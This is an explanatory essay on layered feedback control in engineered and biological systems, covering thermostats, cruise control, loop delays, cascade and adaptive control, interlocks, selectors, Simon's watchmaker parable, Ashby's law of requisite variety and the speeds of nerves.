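# Layered control in complex systems, and why fully automatic systems still need human control

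## Control loops: the basic idea

Automation is the use of machines to run other machines and processes, such as keeping a boiler at its pressure, a ship on its course or a house at its temperature. Its classic aim is to replace the people who did this work by hand or by judgement. Yet engineers still find people working in automated systems. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) cited a 1975 remark by Bibby and colleagues that even a highly automated electric power network needed human beings to supervise, adjust, repair and extend it.

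To judge whether this is a temporary state of the technology or something harder to change, we need to know what an automatic control does. We can start with a very simple one.

### The parts of a loop

In *Cybernetics*, Wiener used the household thermostat, which controls the gas furnace that heats a room, as his example of a control loop with no person in it.

The room is the *plant*, the part of the world that the control acts on. A motor or a vehicle can also be a plant. A thermometer, the *sensor*, measures the room's temperature. The temperature on the dial is the *set-point*, the value that the control should hold. The *error* is the set-point minus the reading. The *controller* compares the set-point with the reading and opens or closes a gas valve to make the error smaller. The furnace is the *actuator*, the device with enough power to change the plant. Anything else that moves the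 temperature, such as heat leaking through the walls, wind or an open door, is a *disturbance*. Textbooks differ slightly in how they divide these parts. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* treats the furnace and room together as the plant because they are so closely tied.

The same chapter gives the example of a house on a morning when it is 50°F (10°C) outside. The thermostat has been set to 55°F overnight, and at six o'clock the set-point moves to 65°F (18°C). The reading is now about ten degrees below the set-point, so the valve opens and the furnace adds heat much faster than the house loses it. The furnace goes off when the room is a little above 65°F and lights again once the room has slowly cooled to a little below it. This cycle continues as long as the set-point stays the same.

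Designers deliberately leave a gap between the temperatures at which a furnace switches on and off, because one that switched at exactly 65°F would keep turning on and off. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling controls, gives 1.1°C as the smallest swing in room temperature that comes with this kind of switching. A narrower gap makes the furnace switch more often, and burners that cycle too often fail early.

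A thermostat's dial only sets a target temperature, but many owners believe it also controls how strongly the heat flows. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, interviewed householders and estimated that between 25% and 50% of Americans held this "valve theory", in which the thermostat works like a tap. An ordinary furnace is either on or off, so a cold room reaches 20°C no sooner with the dial at 25°C than with it at 20°C. At the higher setting, the furnace just keeps heating the room until it reaches 25°C.

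### With feedback and without it

The thermostat is a loop because it uses *feedback*. The sensor measures the result of the last action, and the controller uses that measurement to choose the next one. A heater on a timer has no feedback. It runs from six to eight every morning whatever the room's temperature, which engineers call *open-loop* control. The timer works well enough if someone has correctly worked out how much heat the room needs and every morning is like the one they planned for. It overheats the room on a mild day and stops too soon on a very cold one.

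The thermostat works on both days without any information about the weather. The controller responds only to the error, so it makes no difference whether the heat escaped through the wall or the window.

How much this is worth can be put in figures. The Pearson chapter does it for a car's cruise control, with a deliberately crude model. Opening the throttle by one degree adds 10 mph to the car's speed, and each 1% of uphill slope takes off 5 mph. With *u* for the throttle angle and *w* for the slope, the speed is

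*y* = 10*u* − 5*w*.

The driver wants 65 mph. An open-loop controller divides 65 by 10, sets the throttle to 6.5 degrees and leaves it there. On the flat the car does 65 mph; on a 1% slope it does 60, and on a 2% slope 55. A feedback controller instead sets the throttle to ten times the gap between the desired speed *r* and the measured speed:

*u* = 10(*r* − *y*).

Putting the second equation into the first gives

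*y* = (100*r* − 5*w*) / 101.

The 1% slope now slows the car by 5/101 mph, about a twentieth of a mile an hour, instead of 5 mph. Feedback similarly reduces the effect of changes in the engine. If the engine weakens by a tenth, so that a degree of throttle adds only 9 mph, the open-loop car drops to 58.5 mph on the flat, while the car with feedback loses less than a tenth of a mile an hour.

This kind of feedback leaves a small error. On the flat, the feedback car settles at about 64.4 mph because its controller opens the throttle only in response to an error, so some error must remain to hold the throttle open. Thermostats can fall short in a similar way. In a simulation in *A Brief Visit to the Systems Zoo* (2015), a room with its thermostat set to 18°C levels off slightly below that temperature because heat keeps leaking out while the furnace replaces what has already been lost. The practical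 fix is to set the thermostat slightly above the desired temperature.

A larger limit is the strength of the actuator. In a leakier house on a very cold night, the simulated furnace runs constantly and the room still cools. Every part of the loop works correctly, but the furnace is too small.

The multiplier in the cruise controller, 10 in this case, is its *gain*, which determines how strongly it reacts to an error of a given size. Raising the gain would shrink the remaining error further, but engineers do not make it enormous, mainly because every real loop takes time to respond.

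### Why delay matters

In a shower at the end of a long pipe, turning the tap takes time to change the temperature of the water reaching the bather. If the water is cold, the bather turns the tap towards hot. When nothing happens, the bather turns it further, and the water that eventually arrives is scalding.

Suppose a room has a set-point of 20°C and a unit that can both heat and cool it. The room starts at 18°C, and heat leaks are small enough to ignore. Every ten minutes the controller takes a temperature reading, and over the next ten minutes the unit changes the room's temperature by the full difference between the reading and the set-point. If the reading is up to date, the room reaches 20°C after ten minutes and stays there.

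Now suppose the controller's reading is ten minutes old. At the start, the room and the reading are both 18°C, so the unit adds two degrees. At ten minutes the room is on target at 20°C, but the reading is still 18°C, so the unit adds two more. At twenty minutes the room is at 22°C, the reading is 20°C, and the unit does nothing. The reading reaches 22°C at thirty minutes, and the unit takes off two degrees. That brings the room back to target at forty minutes, but the reading is still 22°C, so the unit takes off another two. The room returns to 18°C, and the cycle repeats every hour without dying down.

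What happens next depends on the size of the correction. The table gives the temperature in °C for the same room and target.

| Minutes | Fresh reading, whole error | Late reading, whole error | Late reading, half the error | Late reading, one and a half times the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| 20 | 20 | 22 | 20 | 24 |
| 30 | 20 | 22 | 20.5 | 22.5 |
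| 40 | 20 | 20 | 20.5 | 16.5 |
| 50 | 20 | 18 | 20.3 | 12.8 |
| 60 | 20 | 18 | 20 | 18 |
| 70 | 20 | 20 | 19.9 | 28.9 |

With half corrections, the room overshoots by half a degree and settles, but with oversized corrections the swings grow. At forty minutes in the last column, the room is at 16.5°C, well below target, yet the unit is cooling it because the reading it has just received is 22.5°C. A late correction can move the temperature away from the target, and a high gain makes that movement larger.

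In this toy room, the dividing line is a correction equal to the whole error. Wiener derived a similar limit for a loop whose machinery only delays its signal by a fixed time; the strength of the feedback must stay below 1. He also warned that a badly designed thermostat can send a house into violent swings of temperature. The astronomer G. B. Airy had already encountered this problem when he used a mechanical speed governor to turn a telescope steadily against the earth's rotation. He wrote in 1840 that the machine "became perfectly wild".

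A loop that works at first can also fail when part of it slows down. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a theoretical controller that tracks its target almost perfectly. When a slow actuator is added and nothing else changes, the loop becomes unstable, and the controller's attempts to correct the motion amplify it.

The same applies when the controller is a person. *A Brief Visit to the Systems Zoo* simulates a car dealer who tries to keep ten days' worth of sales on her lot. She averages sales over five days before reacting, makes up a third of any shortfall with each order, and waits five days for delivery. When sales rise by 10% and stay at the new level, her stock falls, overshoots, and falls again. She decides to react faster. Averaging over two days makes the swings slightly worse if anything, and making up shortfalls over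 two days rather than three makes them much worse. The swings shrink when she slows down and makes up shortfalls over six days. She had been overreacting, given a delivery time she could not change.

So a loop needs a gain that suits its delays, but neither the thermostat nor the cruise control has a mechanism for determining that gain.

### What the thermostat leaves undone

*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* finds that basic loops like this are cheap, well understood and adequate for holding one quantity at a fixed value. But it cautions that the target comes from outside the loop, and that designers choose the gains for a plant they assume will not change.

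A thermostat's target temperature has always come from outside the device. Around 1620 Cornelis Drebbel built an incubator for hens' eggs in which a column of alcohol and mercury expanded as it warmed and lowered a damper over the fire. The length of a rod set the temperature, so whoever cut the rod chose the target. A modern thermostat may have a motion detector that lowers the setting when the room is empty, as in an example in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Control hierarchy*, but something still has to supply the two temperatures it moves between.

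The loop also does not check whether its thermometer is accurate. If the sensor reads two degrees low, a thermostat set to 20°C will hold the room at 22°C, and the controller will compute an error of zero. The loop controls the reading, and it controls the room only as far as the reading matches the room's temperature. Even a working sensor can mislead the controller if it is in the wrong place. One of the engineers who wrote the Pearson chapter had new ovens installed against the wall that holds his thermostat, and when they are in use on a cold day, his study gets too cold unless somebody resets the dial. The chapter also repeats a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a reading below 300 degrees and did so by holding the thermometer under the cold tap.

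In a large building, such errors cost money. *Sensor Incipient Fault Impacts on Building Energy Performance* reports 3,600 simulations of a ten-zone office whose sensors gradually developed faults, as real sensors do. Energy use ranged from 3.3% lower to 18.1% higher than in the same building with fault-free sensors. Lower energy use is not necessarily an improvement, since a building can save energy by letting its rooms get too cold.

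Feedback makes faults of this kind harder to find because it cancels the departures from the target that an inspector would look for. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) cites work by Chahine and Noura on biased temperature sensors, which illustrates how a heating loop can mask the signs of the fault or shift them elsewhere in the system. Bainbridge called this camouflage. The automatic control counteracts the drift, so nobody sees it until it is too large to control.

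van Beers and colleagues produced the effect on purpose. They trimmed the propeller blades of a small self-flying drone, one propeller at a time, and had it hover and follow set paths. With 10% damage it kept close to the path of the undamaged drone. At 15% it sometimes lost control in demanding flight, and at around 30% it did so consistently, shooting upwards with its rotor speeds oscillating. The loss of stability did leave a trace in the rotor speeds, where successive measurements came to resemble one another more closely as the damage grew. But the researchers found that trace by analysing the recordings after the flights. The flight controller was not looking for it, and went on correcting.

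A thermostat cannot determine whether a room should be heated at all. It only compares the measured temperature with the set-point, so it will keep heating the room after the tenants have moved out. If somebody props a window open to let out smoke, the open window is another disturbance for the loop to correct, and the furnace burns more gas to make up for the lost heat. The loop can hold its target exactly even when the heating should be off.

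In an ordinary house, some mix of householder, landlord, repairer and electronics does these jobs, often without anyone having decided who does what. Power grids, aircraft and robots have thousands of loops, and each loop needs the same jobs done. One question is how controls are layered so that some set the targets, adjust the gains and check the sensors of others. Another is whether machines could do every job in such an arrangement, or whether some job would at some time need a human.

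## Controls that operate other controls

A thermostat with a motion detector contains two controls. One is the ordinary loop that operates the gas valve. The other uses the detector's reading to change the set-point. Its plant is the thermostat, and it has no connection to the valve.

A *higher-order control* is a control whose plant is another control. It acts on that control directly, by changing its target, settings, permission to act or design. Turning a thermostat's dial, for example, changes its target. Many other things affect what a thermostat does, but only by changing the room's temperature. An open window makes the furnace run longer but doesn't change the thermostat itself.

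"Higher" describes a relation between two controls, and the higher one may well be the simpler device. It may also be controlled by something else, as when a landlord's energy-saving program chooses the two temperatures that the motion detector switches between.

Higher-order control takes four forms, all of which can occur in one heating system.

| Form | What changes in the thermostat | Example |
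|---|---|---|
| Setting the target | The set-point | A motion detector lowers it from 20°C to 16°C in an empty room |
| Tuning | The numbers in its rule | A program widens the gap between the on and off temperatures because the burner cycles too often |
| Switching or blocking | Whether its output reaches the furnace | A contact on the window frame keeps the furnace off while the window is open |
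| Redesigning | The rule itself | An engineer replaces on-off switching with a rule that uses the weather forecast |

### Setting another control's target

In *cascade control*, the output of an outer feedback controller is the target, or set-point, of an inner one, as Skogestad (2023) explains in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, a review of industrial practice. Electric motors commonly work this way. According to *Robust Control Approaches for Minimizing the Bandwidth Ratio in Multi-Loop Control* (2022), the outer loop usually controls the motor's speed and the inner loop controls the current in its coils, which can change much faster. The flying robot in *Selective Sliding Mode Control Enhances Robustness of Aerial Robots Under Disturbances* (2026) can correct its position only by tilting, so its position loop outputs a target tilt and a faster loop produces it.

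A small calculation shows the effect of the inner loop. In this example, a valve lets steam into a heater, and the steam warms a tank. The valve opening *u*, the steam flow *w* and the tank's temperature *y* are measured as departures from their normal values, so the target is zero. Each stage has a gain of 1, so it passes on its input unchanged. A surge in the steam supply adds 10 to the flow.

With a single controller of gain 4, which measures only the tank,

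*u* = −4*y*, *w* = *u* + 10 and *y* = *w*.

Together these give *y* = −4*y* + 10, so 5*y* = 10 and *y* = 2. The tank stays 2 units too warm.

Now add a flow meter and an inner controller of gain 9. The outer controller no longer moves the valve. It outputs a target for the flow, *t* = −4*y*, and the inner controller works the valve to reach it:

*u* = 9(*t* − *w*).

Since *w* = *u* + 10, this gives 10*w* = 9*t* + 10, or

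*w* = 0.9*t* + 1.

The inner loop has already cut the surge from 10 to 1. Putting *t* = −4*y* and *y* = *w* into this equation gives *y* = −3.6*y* + 1, so *y* = 1/4.6, or about 0.22.

A single controller with a gain of 45 would give the same result in this calculation, because the two controllers together amount to *u* = −45*y*. But the calculation leaves out time. A real tank takes minutes to warm up, and a gain of 45 acting on such a late measurement would produce growing swings, as in the delayed room. The flow meter responds within seconds, so the inner loop can safely have a high gain.

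The inner loop also doesn't help against a disturbance outside it. If a draught adds −10 directly to the tank's temperature, the single controller leaves an error of 2 and the cascade leaves one of about 2.2. The draught doesn't change the flow, so the inner controller has nothing to correct, and it delivers only nine-tenths of the correction that the outer controller sets. The inner loop does compensate for faults in its own part of the process. If the valve clogs and passes half as much steam for each turn, the single controller's corrections halve, while the flow delivered by the inner loop falls only from 90% of its target to 82%.

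All this depends on the inner loop finishing its work before the outer loop changes the target again. Skogestad recommends an outer loop between four and ten times slower than the inner one. The figure of four has a derivation. Suppose that each loop on its own removes about 63% of an error in a time *τ*, with *τ*₁ for the outer loop and *τ*₂ for the inner. In the simplest model, the two together obey

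*τ*₁*τ*₂*s*² + *τ*₁*s* + 1 = 0,

where the solutions *s* give the rates at which an error dies away. The error dies away without oscillating only if the solutions are real numbers, which requires *τ*₁ ≥ 4*τ*₂. When the ratio falls to about three or less, the loops start to interfere with each other, which engineers call "fighting".

Each added controller makes the top loop slower. In a distillation column, a composition controller may set the target of a temperature controller, which sets the target of a flow controller, which moves a valve. If a fourth controller is added on top and each loop is ten times slower than the one below it, the top loop is a thousand times slower than the flow loop, so with a ten-second flow loop the top one takes nearly three hours.

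The target that one layer sets for another can also be a location. *Hierarchical Control*, from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes a delivery robot whose top layer holds a list of places to visit. This layer looks up the coordinates of the next place and passes them down with a limit of 200 steps. The layer below, which is the only one with information about obstacles, steers towards those coordinates, turns left whenever the robot's whisker touches something, and reports whether the robot has arrived.

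### Tuning

The delayed room swung more and more widely when its controller corrected by one and a half times the error. Suppose a second control measured those swings and halved the correction whenever they grew. The first halving would reduce the correction to three-quarters of the error, and the room would settle. Adjusting a controller in this way is called *adaptive control*. Bernhardsson and Åström's lecture slides, *Adaptive Control*, show it as two loops, the regular feedback loop and another that adjusts the controller's parameters.

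A more common method is *gain scheduling*, in which the settings come from a table prepared in advance. An aircraft's response to its control surfaces varies greatly with speed and height, so engineers work out settings for several flight conditions and a scheduler selects among them during flight. *L1 Adaptive Control for Switching Reference Systems* (2021) gives the F-35 fighter and a business jet as examples. In plants that coat steel strip with zinc, a scheduler adjusts the controller to the strip's speed.

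Gain scheduling has no feedback of its own. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) points out that nothing measures whether the new settings have improved the system's performance. Like the heater on a timer, the scheduler works if the people who filled in the table foresaw the conditions. If the aircraft has lost part of a wing, the scheduler still supplies settings for an intact aircraft. Filling in the table can also take a long time and many experiments.

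An adaptive loop can respond to such a change, but it can also go wrong in ways that a fixed controller cannot. Bernhardsson and Åström call the years from 1950 to 1970 the "brave period" of adaptive flight control, when engineers flew schemes without analysing them first, with results that included disasters in flight tests. Rocket engineers are still cautious. Orr and VanZwieten, who worked on launch vehicles for NASA, write that strict flight certification makes many adaptive methods infeasible for rockets. Their own method adapts only a multiplier on the loop's gain, much as the controller on NASA's X-15 rocket plane did.

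### Switching and blocking

The door switch of a microwave oven cuts the power when someone opens the door, regardless of the timer and power setting. Engineers call such a device an *interlock*. It controls only whether the oven can heat the food. IEEE's *Hierarchical Systems* describes the general version, in which a supervisor monitors lower-level machines and enables or disables their moves from one state to another. For example, a lift's supervisor could disable the move from "stopped" to "travelling" while the doors are open.

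A *selector* is a gentler device that compares the outputs of several controllers and passes on only the largest or the smallest. Skogestad (2026), in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, uses one on an oil and gas well. An operator sets the opening of the feed valve by hand, but opening it too far can bring the pressure in the well below 170 bar and damage the reservoir. A pressure controller also calculates an opening, and the selector passes on the smaller of the two.

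Most of the time the operator's figure is smaller and the pressure controller has no effect. As the pressure nears 170 bar, the controller's figure drops below the operator's and takes over. The operator can still close the valve further but cannot open it past the controller's figure. When the pressure recovers, the operator's setting takes effect again automatically. The pressure controller is a *protective control*, one that stays idle until the plant approaches a limit, and in this case it overrides a person.

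### Redesigning

Tuning changes the numbers in a rule, and switching chooses among rules that already exist. Neither is enough when a plant changes so much that no stored rule fits it. In *The Quest for Autonomy Revisited*, Antsaklis (2011) describes a controller for future spacecraft that would have to detect a failure, identify which part had failed and how, and, if necessary, design a new control law during operation. He notes that human operators performed many of these functions in the past, and suggests that a fully autonomous controller should perhaps also be able to repair its own hardware.

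*Hierarchies in Production Management and Control* (Libosvar, 1988) summarises an older scheme by Eckman and Lefkowitz that combines several of these forms in one stack. Ordinary loops at the bottom hold an industrial process at its operating point. Above them, an optimiser chooses that operating point using a mathematical model of the process. The next layer adjusts the model's parameters from time to time to fit the process's recent behaviour. In the top layer, people change the structure of the models or the criteria the optimiser optimises for.

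The boundary between tuning and redesigning is blurred. In *Hierarchical Control Systems*, Findeisen (1978) lets the parameters set by an adapting layer determine both the structure and the numerical values of the algorithm below it. With enough adjustable parameters, a tuner could turn one design into another.

### Levels of other kinds

People use "higher level" for several relations that don't involve one control acting on another. In their 1970 book *Theory of Hierarchical, Multilevel Systems*, Mesarović, Macko and Takahara distinguished three kinds of level, which they called strata, layers and echelons. According to IEEE's *Multilevel systems*, the book laid the theoretical foundation of the field.

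*Strata* are levels of description. An engineer can describe a thermostat as a rule for switching a furnace, as an electrical circuit, or as metal and moving electrons, with each level giving more detail than the last. All three describe the same device, so the circuit carries out the rule by operating, without receiving commands from it.

*Layers* are levels of decision, with the broader and more complex decisions at the top. The motion detector and the thermostat are layers, and so are the four parts of Eckman and Lefkowitz's scheme. Most higher-order control is layered in this sense, although a slow control is not always a higher one. Libosvar distinguishes two kinds of stack. In the first, the upper layers affect only the controls below them. In the second, every layer acts on the process itself, and the upper layers handle its slower changes. For example, a caretaker who puts up sunshades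 each June controls the room's temperature very slowly but does not adjust the thermostat.

*Echelons* are levels of organisation, like the ranks of a company, in which a unit at the top coordinates units that each run their own part of the system. A head office that gives each building an energy target exercises higher-order control over the people and machines that run the heating. Rank alone does not give control, however. An apprentice who resets a thermostat every morning controls it, even if a director who has never touched one is higher in rank. One echelon can also contain many layers, since each building has its own stack of loops, schedules and supervisors.

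Containing a part is different from controlling it. *French Roadmap for complex Systems 2008-2009* (2009) distinguishes hierarchies in which larger things contain smaller ones, such as organisms, organs and cells, from those in which higher things command lower ones, as in a government. A furnace contains its gas valve but does not control it. The thermostat on the wall controls both from outside. Joslyn's *Levels of Control and Closure in Complex Semiotic Systems* discusses theories of levels that run from particles to galaxies. A galaxy holds its stars together by gravity but does not control them, because it has no target for where any star should be.

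### Turchin and Powers

Joslyn also points to the "grand hierarchical control theories", which use control of control to explain how living things and minds acquire new levels. One is by Valentin Turchin, a physicist and computer scientist, and another is by William Powers, an engineer who turned to psychology.

In *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), Turchin argued that evolution takes its largest steps when a new control arises over systems that were previously the highest controls. In such a step, which he called a *metasystem transition*, several copies of a system come under one new control, then multiply and specialise. His sequence for animals begins with movement, which is control of position. Control of movement gives simple responses to a stimulus, control of those responses gives complex reflexes, and control of reflexes gives learnt associations. Control of associations is human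 thinking, and control of thinking is culture. Principia Cybernetica Web applies the idea to the origins of life and of many-celled organisms.

The nervous system fits this account well. A reflex in the spinal cord resists changes in a muscle's length. The brain can set the reflex's target by changing the length it holds, and can tune the reflex by changing how strongly it responds. Multicellular life fits less well. A plant has billions of cells but no organ that sets the targets of all the others; its cells regulate one another through chemical signals. When single cells first joined together, they certainly formed a new whole, but it need not have had a new controller. If any lasting combination of parts counts as control, Turchin's claim applies to almost everything and explains much less.

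Powers's *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973) deals with control within a single organism. It argues that people and animals act to keep their perceptions at target values, varying their movements as needed. A driver on a windy road, for example, keeps the view of the lane steady by constantly adjusting the steering wheel. Powers arranged the control loops in about nine levels, from the intensity of a sensation up to principles and whole systems of ideas. Each level sets the targets for the one below. He added a separate process, *reorganisation*, that redesigns the loops themselves when something vital, such as the body's chemistry, stays away from its proper value.

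Fast movements are a problem for the idea that the cascade uses feedback at every level. A quick jump of the eyes ends within about a tenth of a second, too soon for the new image to pass through the visual system and correct the movement. A pianist's fastest runs leave similarly little time between notes. The nervous system must prepare at least part of such a movement in advance and carry it out without waiting for the result. A follower of Powers can reply that fast loops in the muscles still operate during the run, and that the pianist corrects the sound from one performance to the next. That is plausible, but it makes the run of notes a stored program with feedback only above and below it. Joslyn allows for this with "anticipatory" control, in which an internal model predicts the result of an action.

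### Rings and fights

Higher-order control does not need a top level, although Powers's cascade has one. Suppose that two rooms have equal heating and cooling units, and that each thermostat uses the other room's temperature as its set-point. One room starts at 18°C and the other at 22°C. Both move to 20°C and stop. If a cold gust then cools one room by two degrees, both settle at 19°C. Each loop sets the other's target, so each is a higher-order control of the other. The thermostats keep the two rooms at the same temperature, but that temperature depends on the last disturbance, because nothing outside the two loops sets a target.

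The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch called arrangements without a top *heterarchies*. In a 1945 paper, he considered an animal that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. He showed that a simple circular network of neurons can produce such choices, although no single scale of value can. Human institutions also contain rings. For example, a government appoints judges, who can strike down its orders. Later engineers use the word more loosely. Antsaklis calls his spacecraft controller a heterarchy because elements on the same level can communicate directly, though it still has an executive at the top.

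The relation holds between two controls at a time, so the definition still applies when controls form a ring, although nobody can rank the controls in a ring from lowest to highest.

Two controllers may also share an actuator without either one controlling the other. Skogestad's example is a cow barn with a single fan, which normally runs at half speed. Carbon dioxide should stay below 1,000 parts per million, and the temperature between 5°C and 20°C. On a freezing day in a crowded barn, the carbon dioxide controller would speed the fan up to clear the air, while the temperature controller would slow it down to keep the barn warm. If the fan ran at the sum of their commands, and each controller kept increasing its correction for as long as its error lasted, the two corrections would grow in opposite directions and mostly cancel out, so the fan would hardly change speed. In aircraft, conflicts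 between controls have contributed to fatal accidents.

The two controllers in the barn are of the same order. They act on the same plant, and each disturbs the other. Skogestad resolves the conflict by adding selectors above them in a fixed sequence, where the last selector takes priority. When the air-quality selector is last, the air stays fresh but the temperature in the barn falls below 5°C.

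A fuller version adds a heater and two emergency limits. If the heater is already at full power and the barn cools to 0°C, the fan slows and the carbon dioxide may rise past 1,000 parts per million, but never past 3,000, because higher levels would make the cows ill. In Skogestad's simulation of a day at −20°C, the barn stays at 0°C with about 1,500 parts per million. At −40°C, the carbon dioxide reaches 3,000, the selector for that limit takes over the fan, and the temperature falls to −6.4°C. The selectors only compare fan speeds. Skogestad chose their order, judging that illness would be worse for the cows than cold.

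## Why complex systems are built in layers

Engineers almost always divide the control of a robot or a power grid into layers, although in principle one controller could take in every measurement and work out every command. Nervous systems divide the work in a similar way.

Researchers have given four kinds of reason for building complex systems in layers. Layered systems are easier to assemble and repair, they can absorb a wider range of disturbances, they get around a trade-off between speed and accuracy, and they split one impossible calculation into several manageable ones. These reasons are compatible, but they explain different things. A reason for building a system from parts within parts doesn't by itself explain why one controller should direct another.

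### Assembly and repair

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) tells a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each had about 1,000 parts and whose customers often phoned. Tempus built each watch as a single assembly, which fell to pieces if he put it down unfinished to answer the phone. Hora made subassemblies of ten parts that held together by themselves, joined ten of these into a larger subassembly, and joined ten of the larger ones into a watch. When the phone rang, he lost only his work on the current subassembly, so he prospered while Tempus lost his shop.

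Suppose the phone has a 1% chance of ringing each time either man adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row without a call, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 43 in a million. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies (a hundred small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but each attempt succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora. This was a rough figure, since it charged Hora five parts' work for every attempt, although nine in ten of his attempts run to the full ten parts. If *p* is the chance of a call, the average number of additions it takes to finish an assembly of *n* parts is

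(1/(1 − *p*)ⁿ − 1) / *p*.

By that calculation, Tempus must add a part about 2.3 million times to finish a watch. Hora must do so 10.6 times per assembly, or about 1,170 times per watch, so the true ratio is nearer 2,000. At ten seconds a part, Hora finishes a watch in a little over three hours, while Tempus needs almost nine months of continuous work.

Hora's advantage depends on phone calls interrupting the work. Without them, he would be slower than Tempus, needing 1,110 additions per watch instead of 1,000, because he also has to join his subassemblies together. The two men break even when a call comes about once in 5,000 additions.

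The same structure helps with repairs. If one part of a watch fails and a repairer can test each subassembly by itself, they can find the faulty large subassembly with ten tests, the small one inside it with ten more, and the part with another ten. Without subassemblies, the repairer might have to test all 1,000 parts.

Simon used his story about the watchmaker Hora to argue that complex forms evolve much faster if there are stable intermediate forms to build on, though he warned readers not to take his numbers seriously. He called any system of parts within parts a "hierarchy", whether or not one part has authority over another. No subassembly in Hora's watch sets a target for any other, so the story explains why complex things have modules but not why they have higher-order controls.

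Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* if its parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them. His example was a building perfectly insulated from the outside, with well-insulated walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Suppose one room has cubicles at 16°C and 20°C and another has cubicles at 22°C and 26°C. A temperature difference across a partition halves every fifteen minutes, and the difference between the rooms halves every day. After two hours, the cubicles in each room agree to within 0.02°C, but the rooms are still 5.7°C apart. After four days, the rooms are about 0.4°C apart.

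In the first hours, each room behaves almost independently of the other. Later, only the average temperature of each room matters, and one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the building's temperatures will change. A designer can therefore use a fast controller in each room to manage the cubicles, and a slower controller above them that needs only one temperature reading from each room. The difference in speed between the loops of a cascade allows the same division of control.

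This works only if the connections between the system's groups are weak. Simon conceded that nearly decomposable systems are a vanishingly small share of all conceivable systems, although he believed that they were common in nature. He gave consumer spending as an exception, because it has strong links with most industries in an economy. The introduction to a reprint of *The architecture of complexity* objects more broadly that complex systems have connections that cut across the hierarchy, and that Simon could only hope these were less important. A robot's battery is a connection of this kind, because a motor that draws too much current can lower the voltage for the computer, the cameras and every other motor.

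### Variety

One reason comes from the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby's *law of requisite variety*, which concerns how many different responses a controller needs. The table shows the temperature of a room that starts at 20°C, for each combination of three disturbances and three responses.

| Disturbance | Heat (+2°C) | Do nothing | Cool (−2°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open window (−2°C) | 20 | 18 | 16 |
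| None | 22 | 20 | 18 |
| Strong sun (+2°C) | 24 | 22 | 20 |

A controller with all three responses can keep the room at 20°C whichever disturbance occurs. One without the cooling response cannot get below 22°C in strong sun. Each column contains three different temperatures, so a controller that gives the same response to two disturbances will produce two different temperatures.

Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* states the general rule as

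*V*(*E*) ≥ *V*(*D*) − *V*(*R*) − *K*,

where *V* measures variety on a logarithmic scale, *E* stands for the outcomes, *D* for the disturbances and *R* for the responses. *K* is buffering, the variety that something passive such as a thick wall removes before the controller has to act. Because subtracting logarithms amounts to dividing, a controller with three responses to twelve disturbances must allow at least four different outcomes if there is no buffering. Ashby later connected the law, in *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems*, with Claude Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message. A controller is in the same position as the channel, since it can correct only as much as its signals can carry.

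How much the law explains is open to dispute. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls it a "limited tautology" and argues that treating it as a general truth can lead designers to miss good options. A roof seems to support him, because it gives the same response to rain, hail and snow and keeps the room below dry in all three. A defender of the law can count the roof as buffering, but if anything that works can go under *K*, the law rules nothing out. An ordinary thermostat does fit the law, even though it has only two responses and copes with countless combinations of wind, sun and open doors. If it can switch once a minute, it has about a billion billion possible on-off sequences in an hour, and it only has to keep the room within a degree or so of the target.

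Even where the law of requisite variety holds, it does not require layers, because a single controller with enough responses would satisfy it. The Finnish social philosopher Arvid Aulin's *law of requisite hierarchy*, described in *Law of Requisite Hierarchy* (Joslyn, 1993), gives a reason for layers: the weaker and less certain the available regulators are, the more levels of regulation it takes to get the same result.

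The reasoning is that one loop removes part of a disturbance and a loop above it can remove part of what remains, as in the steam-heated tank. Three loops would reduce an error to a thousandth if each left a tenth of the error that reached it, but it would take ten loops if each left half.

Aulin wrote that more hierarchy can make up for weak regulation only "to a certain extent", and Principia Cybernetica Web notes that extra levels also harm regulation. In the distillation column, for example, each added loop had to be slower than the one beneath it. Often a stronger regulator is the better remedy. If a house is cold because its furnace is too small, a larger furnace can warm it, but a second thermostat above the first will not.

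Aulin also had societies in mind rather than machines. In *The Law of Requisite Hierarchy*, Aulin-Ahmavaara (1979) uses the theory to examine the conditions under which social classes exist. According to *Self-Steering and Social Hierarchy; the Sociocybernetics of Arvid Aulin*, the law implies that a society needs less hierarchy as its production per head rises. In engineering, the law is a plausible rule of thumb with few measurements to support it.

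### Speed and accuracy

A better-supported reason for layering starts from the limits of hardware. A nerve is a bundle of fibres called axons. Thick axons carry signals faster than thin ones, but fewer of them fit into a nerve of a given size, so the nerve must trade speed against the amount of information it can carry. Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures*, argue that the body gets both by using different nerves for different layers.

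The control of the eyes is a clear example. The nerve from the balance organs of the inner ear has about 20,000 axons, each about 3 thousandths of a millimetre across. It serves a reflex that turns the eyes to compensate for head movements, with a delay of about 10 milliseconds. The optic nerve has about a million axons, which are about a fifth as wide. It carries far more detail, but corrections based on vision take about 100 milliseconds.

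Readers can compare the two by moving one hand from side to side in front of a still head. The hand starts to blur at one or two cycles a second. If the hand stays still and the head shakes instead, the hand remains sharp at much higher speeds.

Nakahira and colleagues modelled a similar division of labour in mountain biking, where a reflex layer deals with bumps and a planning layer follows the trail. In their model, each unit of time can bring a disturbance of up to one unit, and the largest error that a loop must allow is at least

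max(0, *T*) + 1/(2ᴿ − 1).

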